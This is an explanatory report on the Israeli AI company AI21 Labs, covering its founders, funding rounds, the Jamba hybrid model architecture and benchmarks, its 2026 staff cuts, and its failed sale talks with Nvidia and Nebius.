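# AI21 Labs: its 2026 restructuring and its partnership with Nvidia

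## AI21 Labs and the events of 2026 in brief

AI21 Labs is an Israeli artificial intelligence company that has mostly built and sold language models, the kind of program behind chatbots and writing assistants. On 18 May 2026 it told employees that it would shrink from about 180 people to about 70, stop selling its models on their own and concentrate on Maestro, its software for tuning AI agents, according to Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*. Talks to sell the company to Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, had just ended, though Nebius became a customer. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly called AI21 a key partner at GTC Berlin, the chip designer's developer conference. An Nvidia blog post, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026), lists AI21 as one of 22 firms that help customers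 adapt Nvidia's own language models, but the Associated Press account of Huang's speech, *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026), does not mention AI21. Little supports the claim in some accounts that AI21 restructured in November 2026. An interview with the founders in the Israeli business newspaper Globes on 5 November, *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* (Gilad [גלעד], 2026), refers in its summary to the earlier dismissal of 60% of the staff and contains no announcement of new cuts.

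### The founders

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. A company profile by Contrary Research describes each founder's earlier work.

Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had co-founded Mobileye, whose driving technology is now in more than 125 million vehicles. In the year AI21 began, Intel bought Mobileye for $15.3 billion, then the highest price ever paid for an Israeli company. Shashua also started OrCam, which makes assistive technology, and the digital bank One Zero, which later became an AI21 customer.

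Shoham earned his doctorate at Yale and became a professor at Stanford, where he led its AI laboratory. He wrote papers and textbooks on game theory and on systems of many interacting agents, long before "agent" became a marketing term. He had also sold the start-up TradingDynamics to the software company Ariba and two others, Katango and Timeful, to Google, where he was a principal scientist.

Goshen came from the business side. "Yoav and Amnon are scientists and I'm not," he said. He learned to program professionally in the Israeli army's Unit 8200, joined the mobile communication start-up Fring in 2007 and founded Crowdx in 2009. Crowdx analysed data for telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon and was later acquired. Goshen's wife, who ran a programming bootcamp with Shoham, introduced the two men, and Shashua joined them soon afterwards.

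Shoham and Goshen ran the company as joint chief executives, with Shashua as chairman, until the summer of 2026. On 7 July, Orbach (אורבך, 2026) reported in the Hebrew news article *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* that Shashua had told the company he meant to leave both it and its board. By then he was giving most of his time to Mobileye, to a robotics firm that Mobileye had bought, and to doubleAI, a second AI company he had co-founded in late 2023.

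Many AI researchers in 2017 were working on computer vision and on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. AI21's three founders focused on language, and they doubted that bigger networks alone would be enough. In 2025 Goshen was still telling interviewers that "deep learning is necessary but not sufficient". In practice this meant connecting a language model to other software, such as a database of facts or a program that does arithmetic by fixed rules, so that the model does not have to do the arithmetic itself. The turn to agents in 2026 was therefore less of a break with the company's past than one might assume from the size of the cuts.

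### The money up to 2023

Training language models costs a great deal before it earns anything, and AI21 paid for it through funding rounds. In a funding round, a young company issues new shares and sells them to a group of investors on agreed terms. Rounds are usually named by letter, with Series B coming before Series C. The company's valuation is the price of one share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares. This figure is extrapolated from the sale of a small part of the company to investors who were optimistic at the time, so it is neither the cash the company holds nor a price someone has offered for the whole firm.

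AI21's valuation more than doubled between July 2022 and August 2023. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI rival AI21 Labs raises $155M in funding* (2023) dates the company's $64 million Series B round to July 2022, and *AI21 Labs riding GenAI wave with $155 million Series C*, in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, gives the valuation in that round as $664 million. On 30 August 2023, AI21 Labs (2023) announced a $155 million Series C round at a valuation of $1.4 billion, which made it a "unicorn", a private start-up valued at a billion dollars or more. On 21 November 2023, AI21 (2023) announced that further investors had brought the round to $208 million at the same valuation.

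AI21 said in August that it had raised $283 million to date, and the extra $53 million brought the total to $336 million in November. Orbach's figure of $636 million is too high because it includes a further $300 million round from 2025 that the company never completed, as Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* revealed.

The August investors included Walden Catalyst, Pitango, SCB10X, b2venture, Samsung Next, Shashua, Google and Nvidia. Calcalist reported that this was Google's and Nvidia's first investment in AI21. Intel Capital and Comcast Ventures joined in November.

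If the $1.4 billion valuation includes the new money, the $208 million bought about 15% of the company; if it does not, about 13%. At least ten investors shared that stake, so the part Nvidia bought in the round must have been smaller, probably much smaller. Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* quotes a January 2026 statement in which AI21 denied having discussed a takeover and described Nvidia as "a business partner and investor". Nvidia had therefore put money into the company its executives praised in Berlin nine months later.

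### Models, agents and deals for staff

A language model is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely next time. After training on enough text, the model can take a forty-page lease and the question "When may the tenant give notice?" and write an answer, a piece of a word at a time. Training does not guarantee that the answer matches the lease. The resulting fluent mistakes are called hallucinations, and in 2023 AI21 was already advertising its models as making fewer of them.

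AI21's Jamba models, first released in March 2024, are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run their trained parameters. Many other developers keep the parameters private and offer their models only through an online service, as OpenAI does with GPT-4. A hospital could run a Jamba model on its own computers to summarise patients' notes without sending them to an outside company, though it would have to supply the hardware and comply with the licence, which may restrict commercial use. AI21 announced in May 2026 that it would halt Jamba's development, according to Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*. Copies downloaded by then still work, but their users can no longer expect a better version.

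An agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes several steps, using tools, to finish a task. For example, a research agent comparing the prices of five competitors might draw up a plan, query a search engine, open the results, copy the prices into a table, use a currency converter for one listed in euros and write a summary. The chance of an error grows with each step. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Much of the work that AI21 kept after May 2026 aims to raise the success rate for whole tasks without making the agent too slow or too expensive. The company calls this agent optimisation.

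Software sellers use the word much more loosely. Shoham complained about this in a July 2025 column for Calcalist, listed on the newspaper's *AI21 Labs* page of stories about the company. He warned that if the hype went on, the term would "lose its meaning before the technology even matures". His complaint was fair, though he had an interest in the matter because his company had launched an agent product four months earlier.

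A talent acquisition, or "acquihire", is a purchase made mainly to hire a company's staff, not to gain its products or revenue. For example, a larger company that has been trying to recruit researchers for years may pay well for a firm that employs 200 of them, even if the firm's product barely sells, and then let the product lapse. The larger company can also get the staff without buying the firm. Globes describes a recent habit among the technology giants of hiring all or some of a smaller company's employees while signing an agreement to use its product, as Google did with the chatbot maker Character. The smaller company still exists legally, perhaps with an office and a few staff, and can truthfully say that nobody has acquired it. Much of the argument over what happened between AI21 and the companies interested in it depends on this difference between buying a company and hiring its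 staff.

### Dates, 2017 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shashua, Shoham and Goshen found AI21 | Contrary Research |
| October 2020 | AI21 releases its first product, the writing assistant Wordtune | Contrary Research |
| 2021 | AI21 introduces Jurassic-1, its first large language model | Contrary Research |
| July 2022 | Series B round of $64 million closes | SiliconANGLE |
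| 30 August 2023 | AI21 announces a Series C round of $155 million, with Nvidia and Google taking part | AI21 Labs |
| 21 November 2023 | AI21 announces that the Series C round has reached $208 million | AI21 |
| Late 2023 | Shashua co-founds the company now called doubleAI | Orbach |
| March 2024 | AI21 releases the first Jamba models | Contrary Research |
| March 2025 | AI21 launches Maestro | Contrary Research |
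| April 2025 | AI21 halts development of Wordtune | Calcalist |
| 10 May 2025 | Calcalist reports that AI21 is raising a $300 million Series D round | Calcalist |
| Late December 2025 | Israeli media report a possible sale to Nvidia | Globes |
| 12 January 2026 | Globes publishes AI21's denial of acquisition talks with Nvidia | Globes |
| 18 May 2026 | AI21 announces the cut from about 180 to about 70 employees and the end of standalone model sales | Ynet |
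| 7 July 2026 | News breaks that Shashua intends to leave AI21 and its board | Orbach |
| 21 October 2026 | Huang speaks at GTC Berlin | McHugh |
| 21 October 2026 | Nvidia lists AI21 among the partners for its Nemotron language models | Briski |
| 5 November 2026 | Globes publishes its interview with Shoham and Goshen | Gilad |

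## Selling language models: Wordtune, Jurassic and Jamba

AI21 sold individuals a writing assistant, Wordtune, and sold companies its language models, first the Jurassic series and then, from 2024, Jamba. Wordtune attracted millions of users and Jamba was cleverly engineered, but sales stayed small for a company that had to keep training new models.

### Wordtune and Jurassic

AI21 launched Wordtune in October 2020. It could suggest an entirely different way of writing a sentence, and it tried to match the user's style. Spelling and grammar checkers at the time could point out a wrong word or a misplaced comma but could not suggest such rewrites, as Kahn explained in *Startup cofounded by A.I. heavy hitters debuts editing tool* (2020). Wordtune's basic version was free, and heavier users paid. Contrary Research counted 10 million users and 782 million suggested rewrites by August 2025. That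 is about 78 suggestions per user in almost five years, so most users probably tried it a few times and then stopped using it.

According to Shoham, the founders never meant Wordtune to be their core business, and from 2021 they concentrated on selling to companies. After ChatGPT appeared, general chatbots could rewrite sentences and do much else. AI21 stopped developing Wordtune in April 2025. According to Startupim's *AI21 Labs News*, a summary of other outlets' reports, customers kept their access but could expect no new features, and seven of the product's staff lost their jobs. Calcalist later described the end of Wordtune as the start of AI21's cutbacks and the first visible sign of deeper trouble. At about the same time, senior researchers and executives began leaving for new start-ups in growing numbers.

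AI21 offered its Jurassic models to software developers through AI21 Studio, an online service. A shop's software, for example, could send AI21 a product's details and receive a description for the shop's website. Jurassic-1, from 2021, was one of the largest language models on the market, and Contrary Research rates it above DaVinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. AI21 had moved on to Jurassic-2 by the time the World Economic Forum profiled the company.

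AI21 argued that most businesses were paying for language-model abilities they never used and getting errors that a more focused model would avoid. In its November 2023 funding announcement, it called general-purpose models a "jack of all trades" and said that a company needs only a few language tasks, such as summarising or answering questions about documents. The argument holds only if the narrow model is cheaper or more accurate than the general one, and the prices and test results below suggest that AI21's models often were neither.

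AI21 did find well-known customers. Contrary Research lists the games company Ubisoft, the data firm Clarivate, the jobs site Glassdoor and the French retailers Auchan and Fnac. Fnac used a Jamba model to classify inventory data and reportedly got 26% better output with 40% less delay, though Contrary Research does not explain how quality was measured. Shoham told Globes in a March 2025 interview that organisations using Jamba saw "almost zero errors". His example was the bank One Zero, which is not fully independent of AI21 because Shashua founded the bank and co-founded AI21.

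### How Jamba saves memory

Most language models are transformers, networks that rely on a calculation called attention. Text enters the model as tokens, which in English are usually pieces of a word three or four characters long. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The key works roughly like a label and the value like the contents. To produce the next token, the layer compares the newest token's query with every earlier key and blends the values whose keys match best. So if someone asks about the notice period in a forty-page lease, the model can draw directly on a clause from page 3.

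Recomputing all those keys and values for every new word would waste a lot of work, so the computer keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and with a long enough document it no longer fits on the chip.

In December 2023 two researchers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, published a design called Mamba that does not use the cache. A Mamba layer keeps a summary of the text so far and updates it as each token arrives. The summary stays the same size however long the text is, so the layer must discard old details to make room for new ones. Unlike attention, which can use any earlier token directly, Mamba cannot recover a detail that is missing from its summary.

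In *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) combined the two. Their model has 32 layers in four blocks, each with one attention layer and seven Mamba layers. They chose this mixture after experiments on smaller models. In one experiment, the models had to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" after seeing a few examples. A model with attention throughout scored 84.1, a model with only Mamba layers 48.8 and a hybrid 90.9. The pure Mamba model often produced answers such as "Funny" or "3/10", which were not among the permitted labels. Lieber and colleagues suspect that a model without attention has trouble picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt. One attention layer in eight was enough to fix this problem, and one in four did practically no better in a broader set of tests.

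The memory saving follows from a short formula:

cache size = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the computer stores both a key and a value. A layer makes several comparisons in parallel, each in its own "head", and the head size is how many numbers one key contains. With 8 key-value heads of size 128, two bytes per number and a text of 262,144 tokens (which AI21 writes as 256K), the cache needs 32 GiB if all 32 layers use attention, and 4 GiB if only 4 do. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 1.07 billion bytes.

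Lieber and colleagues report the same totals of 4 GB for Jamba and 32 GB for Mixtral, a similarly sized model from the French company Mistral AI that uses attention in every layer. Their paper confirms the number of attention layers, the text length and the two bytes, but it does not give the number or size of the heads. Hugging Face's *Jamba model configuration*, part of the software used to run the model, lists 8 key-value heads, and dividing its layer width of 4,096 by its 32 attention heads gives a head size of 128. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) gives the same figures for Mixtral. The formula also gives the right answer for a much larger model that AI21's Jamba Team (2024) described in *Jamba-1.5*.

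| Model | Attention layers | Key-value heads | Head size | Cache for 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 32 GiB |
| Jamba | 4 | 8 | 128 | 4 GiB |
| Jamba-1.5-Large | 9 | 8 | 128 | 9 GiB |

With Hugging Face's settings and two bytes per value, the summaries in Jamba's 28 Mamba layers take up about 9 MiB in total, regardless of the text's length. That is less than 0.25% of the size of the cache.

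The comparison slightly overstates Jamba's advantage, because Mixtral supports texts of only about 32,000 tokens, and at that length its cache also needs 4 GiB. It is fairer to say that Jamba could handle a text eight times as long with a cache of the same size.

The third ingredient, mixture of experts, reduces computation rather than memory use. Each layer contains an ordinary neural-network block besides its attention or Mamba part. In every second layer, Jamba has 16 versions of this block, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks two of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters at a time. All 52 billion must still fit in memory, where they take up 52 GB at one byte each. AI21 chose these numbers so that the model would fit on a single 80 GB Nvidia chip with room for a text of 140,000 tokens.

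Jamba's design helps most with very long documents. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the cache would be about 125 MiB with attention in every layer and 16 MiB in Jamba, a negligible difference next to 52 GB of parameters. Lieber and colleagues found that Jamba produced text three times as fast as Mixtral when the input was 128,000 tokens long, but that the two ran at similar speeds on short inputs. Jamba's advantage would therefore matter to a bank that wanted to search 800 pages of filings at once, but not to a shop that needed a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries.

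### Jamba against its rivals

The first Jamba was roughly level with other free models of early 2024. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.4, against 70.6 for Mixtral and 69.8 for Meta's Llama-2 70B. It was weaker at programming, scoring 29.3 on the HumanEval test, against 34.8 for Mixtral.

By August 2024, Jamba-1.5-Large trailed competing models on the MMLU and HumanEval benchmarks. It had 398 billion parameters and scored 80.0 on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.6 with less than a fifth as many parameters. On HumanEval, Jamba scored 71.3, compared with 80.5 for the Llama model and 92 for Mistral Large 2.

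Jamba's strength was handling long texts. RULER is a set of artificial tasks, such as finding a planted sentence or tracking a chain of variables through a long text. Jamba-1.5-Large still scored 93.9 on it at 256K tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B fell to 66.6 and Mistral Large 2 to 23.7 at 128K. The gap was much smaller on questions about real novels. Jamba-1.5-Large beat Llama 3.1 70B by 80.4 to 78.2 on multiple-choice questions and lost by 34.9 to 36.7 on open ones. AI21 ran many of these tests itself, but it also published the results where Jamba lost, which is some reason to trust the numbers.

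These scores are now out of date. In August 2025, when the newest version was Jamba 1.7, Contrary Research ranked AI21's models 107th and 141st on LM Arena, a public ranking site, though elsewhere the same profile gives the rank as 91st. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were at the top. By either figure, Jamba was far behind the leaders, and it was also outside the top ten for long queries, where it should have done best. Rivals kept releasing new models in 2026, while AI21 announced in May that it would stop developing Jamba.

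Shoham told Globes in March 2025 that AI21's customers were businesses and that "they don't pay much attention to these rankings". There is some truth in this, since a bank can test a model on its own documents and has little use for strangers' votes. But at least one customer, the games company Latitude, did pay attention. It used AI21 for most of its premium models and was largely satisfied with them, but an executive there told Contrary Research that they were "lagging behind OpenAI" and that ChatGPT was well ahead in the data on users' preferences.

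### Why the models earned too little

AI21 has never published its revenue. Calcalist wrote in May 2026 that, according to industry estimates, annual revenue had been below $50 million for several years. Contrary Research cites unverified estimates of $57.8 million to $111.6 million for 2024. Calcalist's figure seems more reliable, because Contrary Research also counted a funding round that AI21 never completed.

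AI21's price list gives an idea of how much text a company has to process to earn such sums. In 2025 AI21 charged $2 per million input tokens for Jamba Large and $8 per million output tokens. A customer who filled the model's 262,144-token capacity, about 800 pages, paid 52 cents for the input and less than a cent for a one-page answer. At that rate, AI21 would have needed to process about 95 million such documents a year, or 260,000 a day, to take in $50 million. Jamba Mini cost a tenth as much for input. Customers could also negotiate their own contracts, so not all of AI21's income depended on these prices, but they show why selling text by the token suits companies with enormous numbers of users.

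AI21 said in its May 2026 statement, quoted in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, that the models "are not a sufficient source of income on their own". Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* gives a similar account. AI21 blamed "developments in the field of AI" and did not mention competitors, prices or the cost of training. Shoham had been more open a year earlier, when he told Globes that AI21 had spent little on its brand and had not built a public chatbot like those that made its competitors famous. He raised the question of whether this was a mistake and answered, "I don't know". He said a chatbot would have been very expensive and might have meant raising a few hundred million dollars more.

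Outside commentators are more critical. Calcalist blames the huge investment in computing needed to compete with the largest companies, the small Israeli market, an expensive organisation and a tendency to work on too many products at once. The introduction to Gilad's interview with the founders in November 2026 similarly says that AI21 had changed its business focus four times. Contrary Research adds the shortage of money and the falling price of competing models.

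The cost of training probably matters most, because it recurs with every new generation of models and a company with more customers can spread it more thinly. AI21 had raised $336 million in total, while OpenAI's latest funding round as of August 2025 was worth $40 billion. Shoham told Globes that AI21's technology did not need "that kind of wastefulness". Jamba's design partly supports him, since it made long documents cheaper to process, but AI21 still had to train a new model whenever a rival released a better one.

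The difference in scale has since grown. According to AI Founders (2026), a Czech newsletter, OpenAI took in $10 billion in a single quarter for the first time in 2026. At that rate, it takes in $50 million, Calcalist's upper limit for AI21's annual revenue, in about eleven hours. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic still spent more than it earned, even though its revenue grew twelvefold.

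Falling prices hurt a small seller more than a large one. Contrary Research cites a June 2025 survey by the investment firm a16z, which found that businesses were turning to closed models, whose parameters are private, as these became cheaper. Latitude's executive called OpenAI "significantly cheaper" than AI21, even though AI21's main technical achievement was a more economical model.

Free open-weight models must have limited what AI21 could charge, although neither AI21's statement nor Calcalist's analysis mentions them. By August 2024 anyone could download Llama 3.1 70B, which did better than Jamba-1.5-Large on most standard tests. AI21 had also released the first Jamba under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so a customer with suitable hardware could run the model without paying AI21. AI21 could still sell hosting, support and adaptation to the customer's needs, but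 cloud companies and consultants sell those too.

### Cohere and Mistral

Cohere and Mistral show that companies other than the largest laboratories can sell language models. Cohere, from Toronto, started in 2019 and Mistral, from Paris, in 2023, six years after AI21. Calcalist reported in May 2026 that Mistral was earning about $400 million a year and Cohere about $200 million. These are run rates, which extrapolate a recent period to a full year and so tend to make a growing company look larger. Even so, on Calcalist's estimates, Mistral was earning at least eight times as much as AI21, and Cohere at least four times as much. On the highest estimate for AI21, $111.6 million in 2024, Cohere was earning less than twice as much.

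The two companies' revenue therefore weakens the claim considerably, but it doesn't show that they are profitable, and both have relied on investors. By August 2025, Cohere had raised $1.6 billion and Mistral $1 billion, according to Contrary Research. AI21 had a fraction of this, which may explain part of its trouble. But investors also tend to fund companies that are already selling well, so it is hard to say whether the funding or the sales came first.

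Like AI21 with Jamba, Mistral gave models away and emphasised efficiency, and Contrary Research considers its models the closest to AI21's. But Mistral also had a famous name and a chatbot, Le Chat, both of which Shoham said AI21 lacked. In July 2025 Mistral launched a business edition of Le Chat that connects to a company's files, and its customers include the bank BNP Paribas and the network equipment maker Cisco. Free models can evidently serve as advertising for paid products. AI21 had a consumer product, Wordtune, two years before ChatGPT, but it did only one job and did little to make the name Jamba known.

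Cohere's strategy was closer to AI21's, as it sold to businesses rather than the general public. It worked with several large cloud providers, and its partners included Oracle, Accenture and McKinsey. By the autumn of 2026 Cohere's website also listed a workplace platform named North, a search product, and private installations on a customer's own computers. Cohere still develops its own language models, but they are now part of a larger package. This is consistent with AI21's statement, because AI21 said only that models were not enough "on their own". AI21 had begun to build its own package with Maestro in 2025, by which time Cohere had raised almost five times as much money as AI21.

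Cohere also has customers for whom depending on the largest American laboratories is a problem. In September 2026 Cohere (2026) announced an agreement to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha and described the pair as suppliers of "sovereign AI for governments and highly regulated industries". Sovereign AI means systems that a country or organisation can control without depending on a foreign supplier. A ministry may accept a somewhat weaker model in return for that control, which gives a smaller seller some protection from competition on price and test scores. The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026) and still needed approval from regulators (Potter, 2026). On 29 October Cohere (2026) opened a funding round with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars, which it called the largest private capital raise in Canadian history.

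Aleph Alpha's record is closer to AI21's. It also began in 2019 as a developer of large models and later turned to software and consulting for businesses and public bodies. So of the four smaller companies here, one stopped selling models on their own, one had moved away from them before it agreed to merge, and two still sell models alongside other things.

Governments and large national companies have helped pay for the sovereign strategy. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) reports that the German retail group Schwarz planned to provide €500 million and that a consortium with Canadian government backing might invest another $3 billion. Israel, AI21's home country, had budgeted only one billion shekels, roughly $300 million, for its entire national AI programme up to 2027. Shoham, who advised the programme, told Globes that it needed ten times as much.

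## The unfinished funding round and the failed sales to Nvidia and Nebius

AI21 had no government backing and, after Wordtune, no large consumer business, so it needed either new investors or a buyer. It had last completed a funding round in November 2023. In 2025 it negotiated a $300 million investment with Google and Nvidia, but the deal never closed. Talks with Nvidia about a larger deal then ended without an agreement, and talks about a sale to Nebius ended in May 2026 with a commercial contract instead.

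### The $300 million round

On 10 May 2025, Calcalist's *AI21 Labs raising $300 million Series D* reported that Google and Nvidia were backing a new round, which would bring AI21's total funding to $636 million. Calcalist credited the news to Business Insider. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs raises $300M from Google and Nvidia* (2025) described the money as "reportedly raised" and cited Calcalist as confirmation, although Calcalist had written only that AI21 was raising it.

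Calcalist also repeated the mistake on 30 December 2025, writing that AI21 had reportedly completed the round, though it noted that the company had never confirmed this. On 1 January 2026 it corrected the story, reporting that AI21 had never closed or formally announced the round and that the money had never appeared in the company's capital structure, the record of who owns which shares.

Globes wrote on 12 January that AI21 had agreed on the investment with Nvidia and Google but that the funding "was not completed". The two reports are compatible, because investors usually agree on the main terms first, in a mostly non-binding document. They then examine the company's finances and contracts, sign the final agreements and transfer the money. A round can fail at any of these later steps, and neither newspaper says at which step this one failed.

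The missing $300 million explains most of the confusion over how much AI21 has raised. Adding it to the $336 million that AI21 had actually raised gives $636 million. Orbach, who wrote Calcalist's original story in May 2025, still quoted that total on 7 July 2026, six months after the correction. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*, from 30 December 2025, gives "almost $700 million" without a breakdown, probably by rounding up the same $636 million. Two weeks later Globes lowered its figure to no more than $336 million. Calcalist's *There are talks with Nvidia and others*, from 8 January, understated AI21's total funding as $208 million, which was the size of the Series C round alone.

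The difference matters for the sale talks, because the amount a company has raised affects the lowest price its investors will accept. Venture investors often hold shares that entitle them to recover their money before founders and employees receive anything. AI21's terms are not public, but suppose all its investors have this right and a buyer offers $500 million. If they had put in $336 million, they would get it all back, leaving $164 million. If they had put in $636 million, they would lose $136 million and the employees' shares would be worthless. Globes wrote in January that AI21's fairly low funding left room for a sale that would at least repay the investors.

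According to Calcalist, AI21 attributed the delay to investment talks having turned into acquisition talks. This is plausible, since a company considering buying a whole start-up has little reason to buy a small part of it first. AI21 also blamed the war in Israel for some of its difficulty in raising money, and maintained that it had enough cash. The war is a weaker explanation, because AI21 had raised the last $53 million of its Series C during the war, and Calcalist described 2025 as a year of surging investment in Israeli technology, with several very large rounds.

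### What Nvidia was said to want

On 30 December 2025, Calcalist's *Nvidia in advanced talks to acquire AI21 in $2-3 billion deal* reported that the talks had advanced in recent weeks and reached "the most senior levels". Google had also looked into buying AI21 earlier. According to Calcalist, Nvidia was mainly interested in AI21's roughly 200 employees, most of whom had advanced degrees and rare experience in developing AI.

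Calcalist put the price at roughly $10 million to $15 million per employee:

$2 billion ÷ 200 = $10 million

$3 billion ÷ 200 = $15 million

This calculation assigns no value to AI21's software, customers and patents, and it values all employees equally. It still allows a comparison with 2023, when AI21 had 260 employees and a valuation of $1.4 billion, or $5.4 million per employee. The reported price per employee was two to three times as high, although estimated revenue had stayed at about $50 million a year. A buyer would have paid 40 to 60 times that revenue, which makes sense only if it wanted something other than the existing business.

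The figure of $2 billion to $3 billion was probably AI21's asking price rather than an offer from Nvidia. Globes reported on the same day that AI21 was looking for more than $2 billion and that the companies negotiating with it were sure they could pay far less. In May 2026, Calcalist wrote that AI21's shareholders had wanted to sell at a valuation of $2 billion to $3 billion, but that prospective buyers had been unwilling to pay that much.

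Even a $3 billion price would have equaled about 5% of Nvidia's cash, which Calcalist put at roughly $60 billion. Nvidia had already bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox for $7 billion and two smaller Israeli firms, Deci and Run:ai, for $1 billion combined. It employed about 5,000 people in Israel and had just announced a campus in Kiryat Tivon for up to 10,000 employees by 2031. AI21's staff would have increased Nvidia's Israeli workforce by about 4%, but an unusually high share of them were language-model specialists. Calcalist did not report what Nvidia planned for them to work on.

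Many other outlets soon carried the story, but most relied on Calcalist. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to buy Israeli AI startup AI21 for $3B* (2025), SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could acquire LLM startup AI21 Labs for $3B* (2025) and The Decoder's *Nvidia reportedly in talks to acquire AI start-up AI21 Labs* all cite Calcalist's report, so they add little independent support. Globes is a better check because it had its own sources and an internal AI21 email.

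### The confirmation and the denial

AI21's founders and the company itself gave different accounts of the talks within two weeks.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | AI21 | Declines to comment | Calcalist |
| 30 December 2025 | Nvidia | Declines to comment | Reuters |
| 30 December 2025 | Goshen, in an email to staff | AI21 and Nvidia both denied the report; AI21 is in talks with several parties, "including Nvidia" | Globes |
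| 7 January 2026, reported on 8 January | Shashua, to Bloomberg | "There are talks with Nvidia, there are talks with others", but nothing ready for the press | Calcalist |
| Reported on 12 January 2026 | AI21 | "The company has not held discussions with Nvidia about an acquisition" | Globes |

Goshen and Shashua agree that AI21 was talking to Nvidia. AI21's statement does not directly contradict this, because it denies only talks about an acquisition. Shashua did not use the word "acquisition" in the remark Calcalist quoted, although Calcalist wrote in a headline that he had confirmed "acquisition discussions".

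Globes suggested one way to reconcile the statements. AI21 could have truthfully denied acquisition talks while discussing a deal with Nvidia for AI21's staff and a licence. Globes' report of 30 December supports this reading, since some potential buyers had wanted this structure.

Shashua and Goshen may instead have been talking about an investment. Nvidia had agreed to invest in the unfinished Series D round, and the two sides may still have been discussing it. But this fits poorly with AI21's explanation that the investment talks had turned into acquisition talks. That explanation is consistent with the denial only if the would-be buyer was someone other than Nvidia, perhaps Google, which had also been due to invest.

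The denial may also have been untrue. A company known to be for sale may lose staff and customers, and it has less bargaining power if the sale falls through. AI21 declined to issue a formal denial in December and issued one only after its chairman had spoken on television, which suggests that it was trying to contain the damage. Malik (2026), in *NBIS Stock Tests Rally After Report Flags Acquisition Talks*, cites a report by the technology publication The Information that AI21 had discussed a sale to Nvidia in 2025. This weakens the denial, but "sale" can loosely mean a deal that covers only staff and a licence.

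The reading suggested by Globes seems the most likely, because it doesn't require anyone to have lied and matches what buyers reportedly wanted. It doesn't explain why Goshen told employees in his email that Nvidia had denied the story, when Reuters reported that Nvidia had declined to comment. Nvidia may have denied it privately to the reporter before publication, but none of these accounts includes a public denial.

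### Hiring a company's staff without buying the company

Days before the AI21 report, Nvidia had made a much larger deal of this kind with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Calcalist described Nvidia as "acquiring the founder and staff" for $20 billion and gaining access to their technology. Globes cited the Groq deal as an example of a buyer hiring most or all of a company's employees and licensing its technology without buying the intellectual property.

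In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders, including employees who own shares, and gets the whole company, with its contracts, debts, office lease and, at least at first, all its employees. In a deal like Groq's, the buyer pays the company for a licence and offers jobs only to the people it wants. The other employees stay at a firm that may have lost its founders and best engineers. They keep any shares they own, but the licence fee may account for most of the shares' remaining value.

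The buyer pays the fee to the company rather than to its shareholders, so investors profit only if the company distributes the money, for example as a dividend. A large enough fee can make this as good for them as a sale, but with a smaller one they may have to choose between taking the cash out and leaving it in to fund whatever business remains.

Competition authorities review large purchases of companies, which can take many months. Hiring a company's people and licensing its software does not automatically count as such a purchase, so the parties can often finish the deal sooner. An authority may still investigate if it thinks the result amounts to a takeover. Globes reported that some of AI21's potential buyers preferred a hiring and licensing deal to avoid a long approval process.

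The structure probably suited Groq better than AI21. Nvidia sells chips, and Groq had chip technology that Nvidia could license. But anyone could already use AI21's first Jamba model for free. AI21's Maestro software was private, but the reports about Nvidia's interest focus on the company's staff.

A buyer that pays mainly for people risks losing them. Google paid about $2.7 billion in its deal with the chatbot maker Character to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the most influential researchers in AI. In June 2026, less than two years later, Globes reported that he was leaving for OpenAI, which left Google with its licence but without the researcher it had mainly paid for.

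### Nebius: from a purchase to a contract

AI21's talks with its next potential buyer, Nebius, became public in April 2026. The Information discussed the talks on its video programme on 9 April, and Israeli newspapers relayed its report the same day. Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* said that the financial terms were undisclosed.

Nebius is a Dutch company that former executives of the Russian search engine Yandex set up after selling most of Yandex's business. It had signed very large data-centre contracts with Meta and Microsoft. According to Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs*, its shares had risen 523% in a year and the company was worth $32 billion. At a price of $2 billion, AI21 would have cost about 6% of Nebius's value, and Nebius could have paid partly in its own highly priced shares. Nvidia had already invested hundreds of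 millions of dollars in Nebius and planned to invest another $2 billion, so a purchase would have joined two companies in which Nvidia held stakes.

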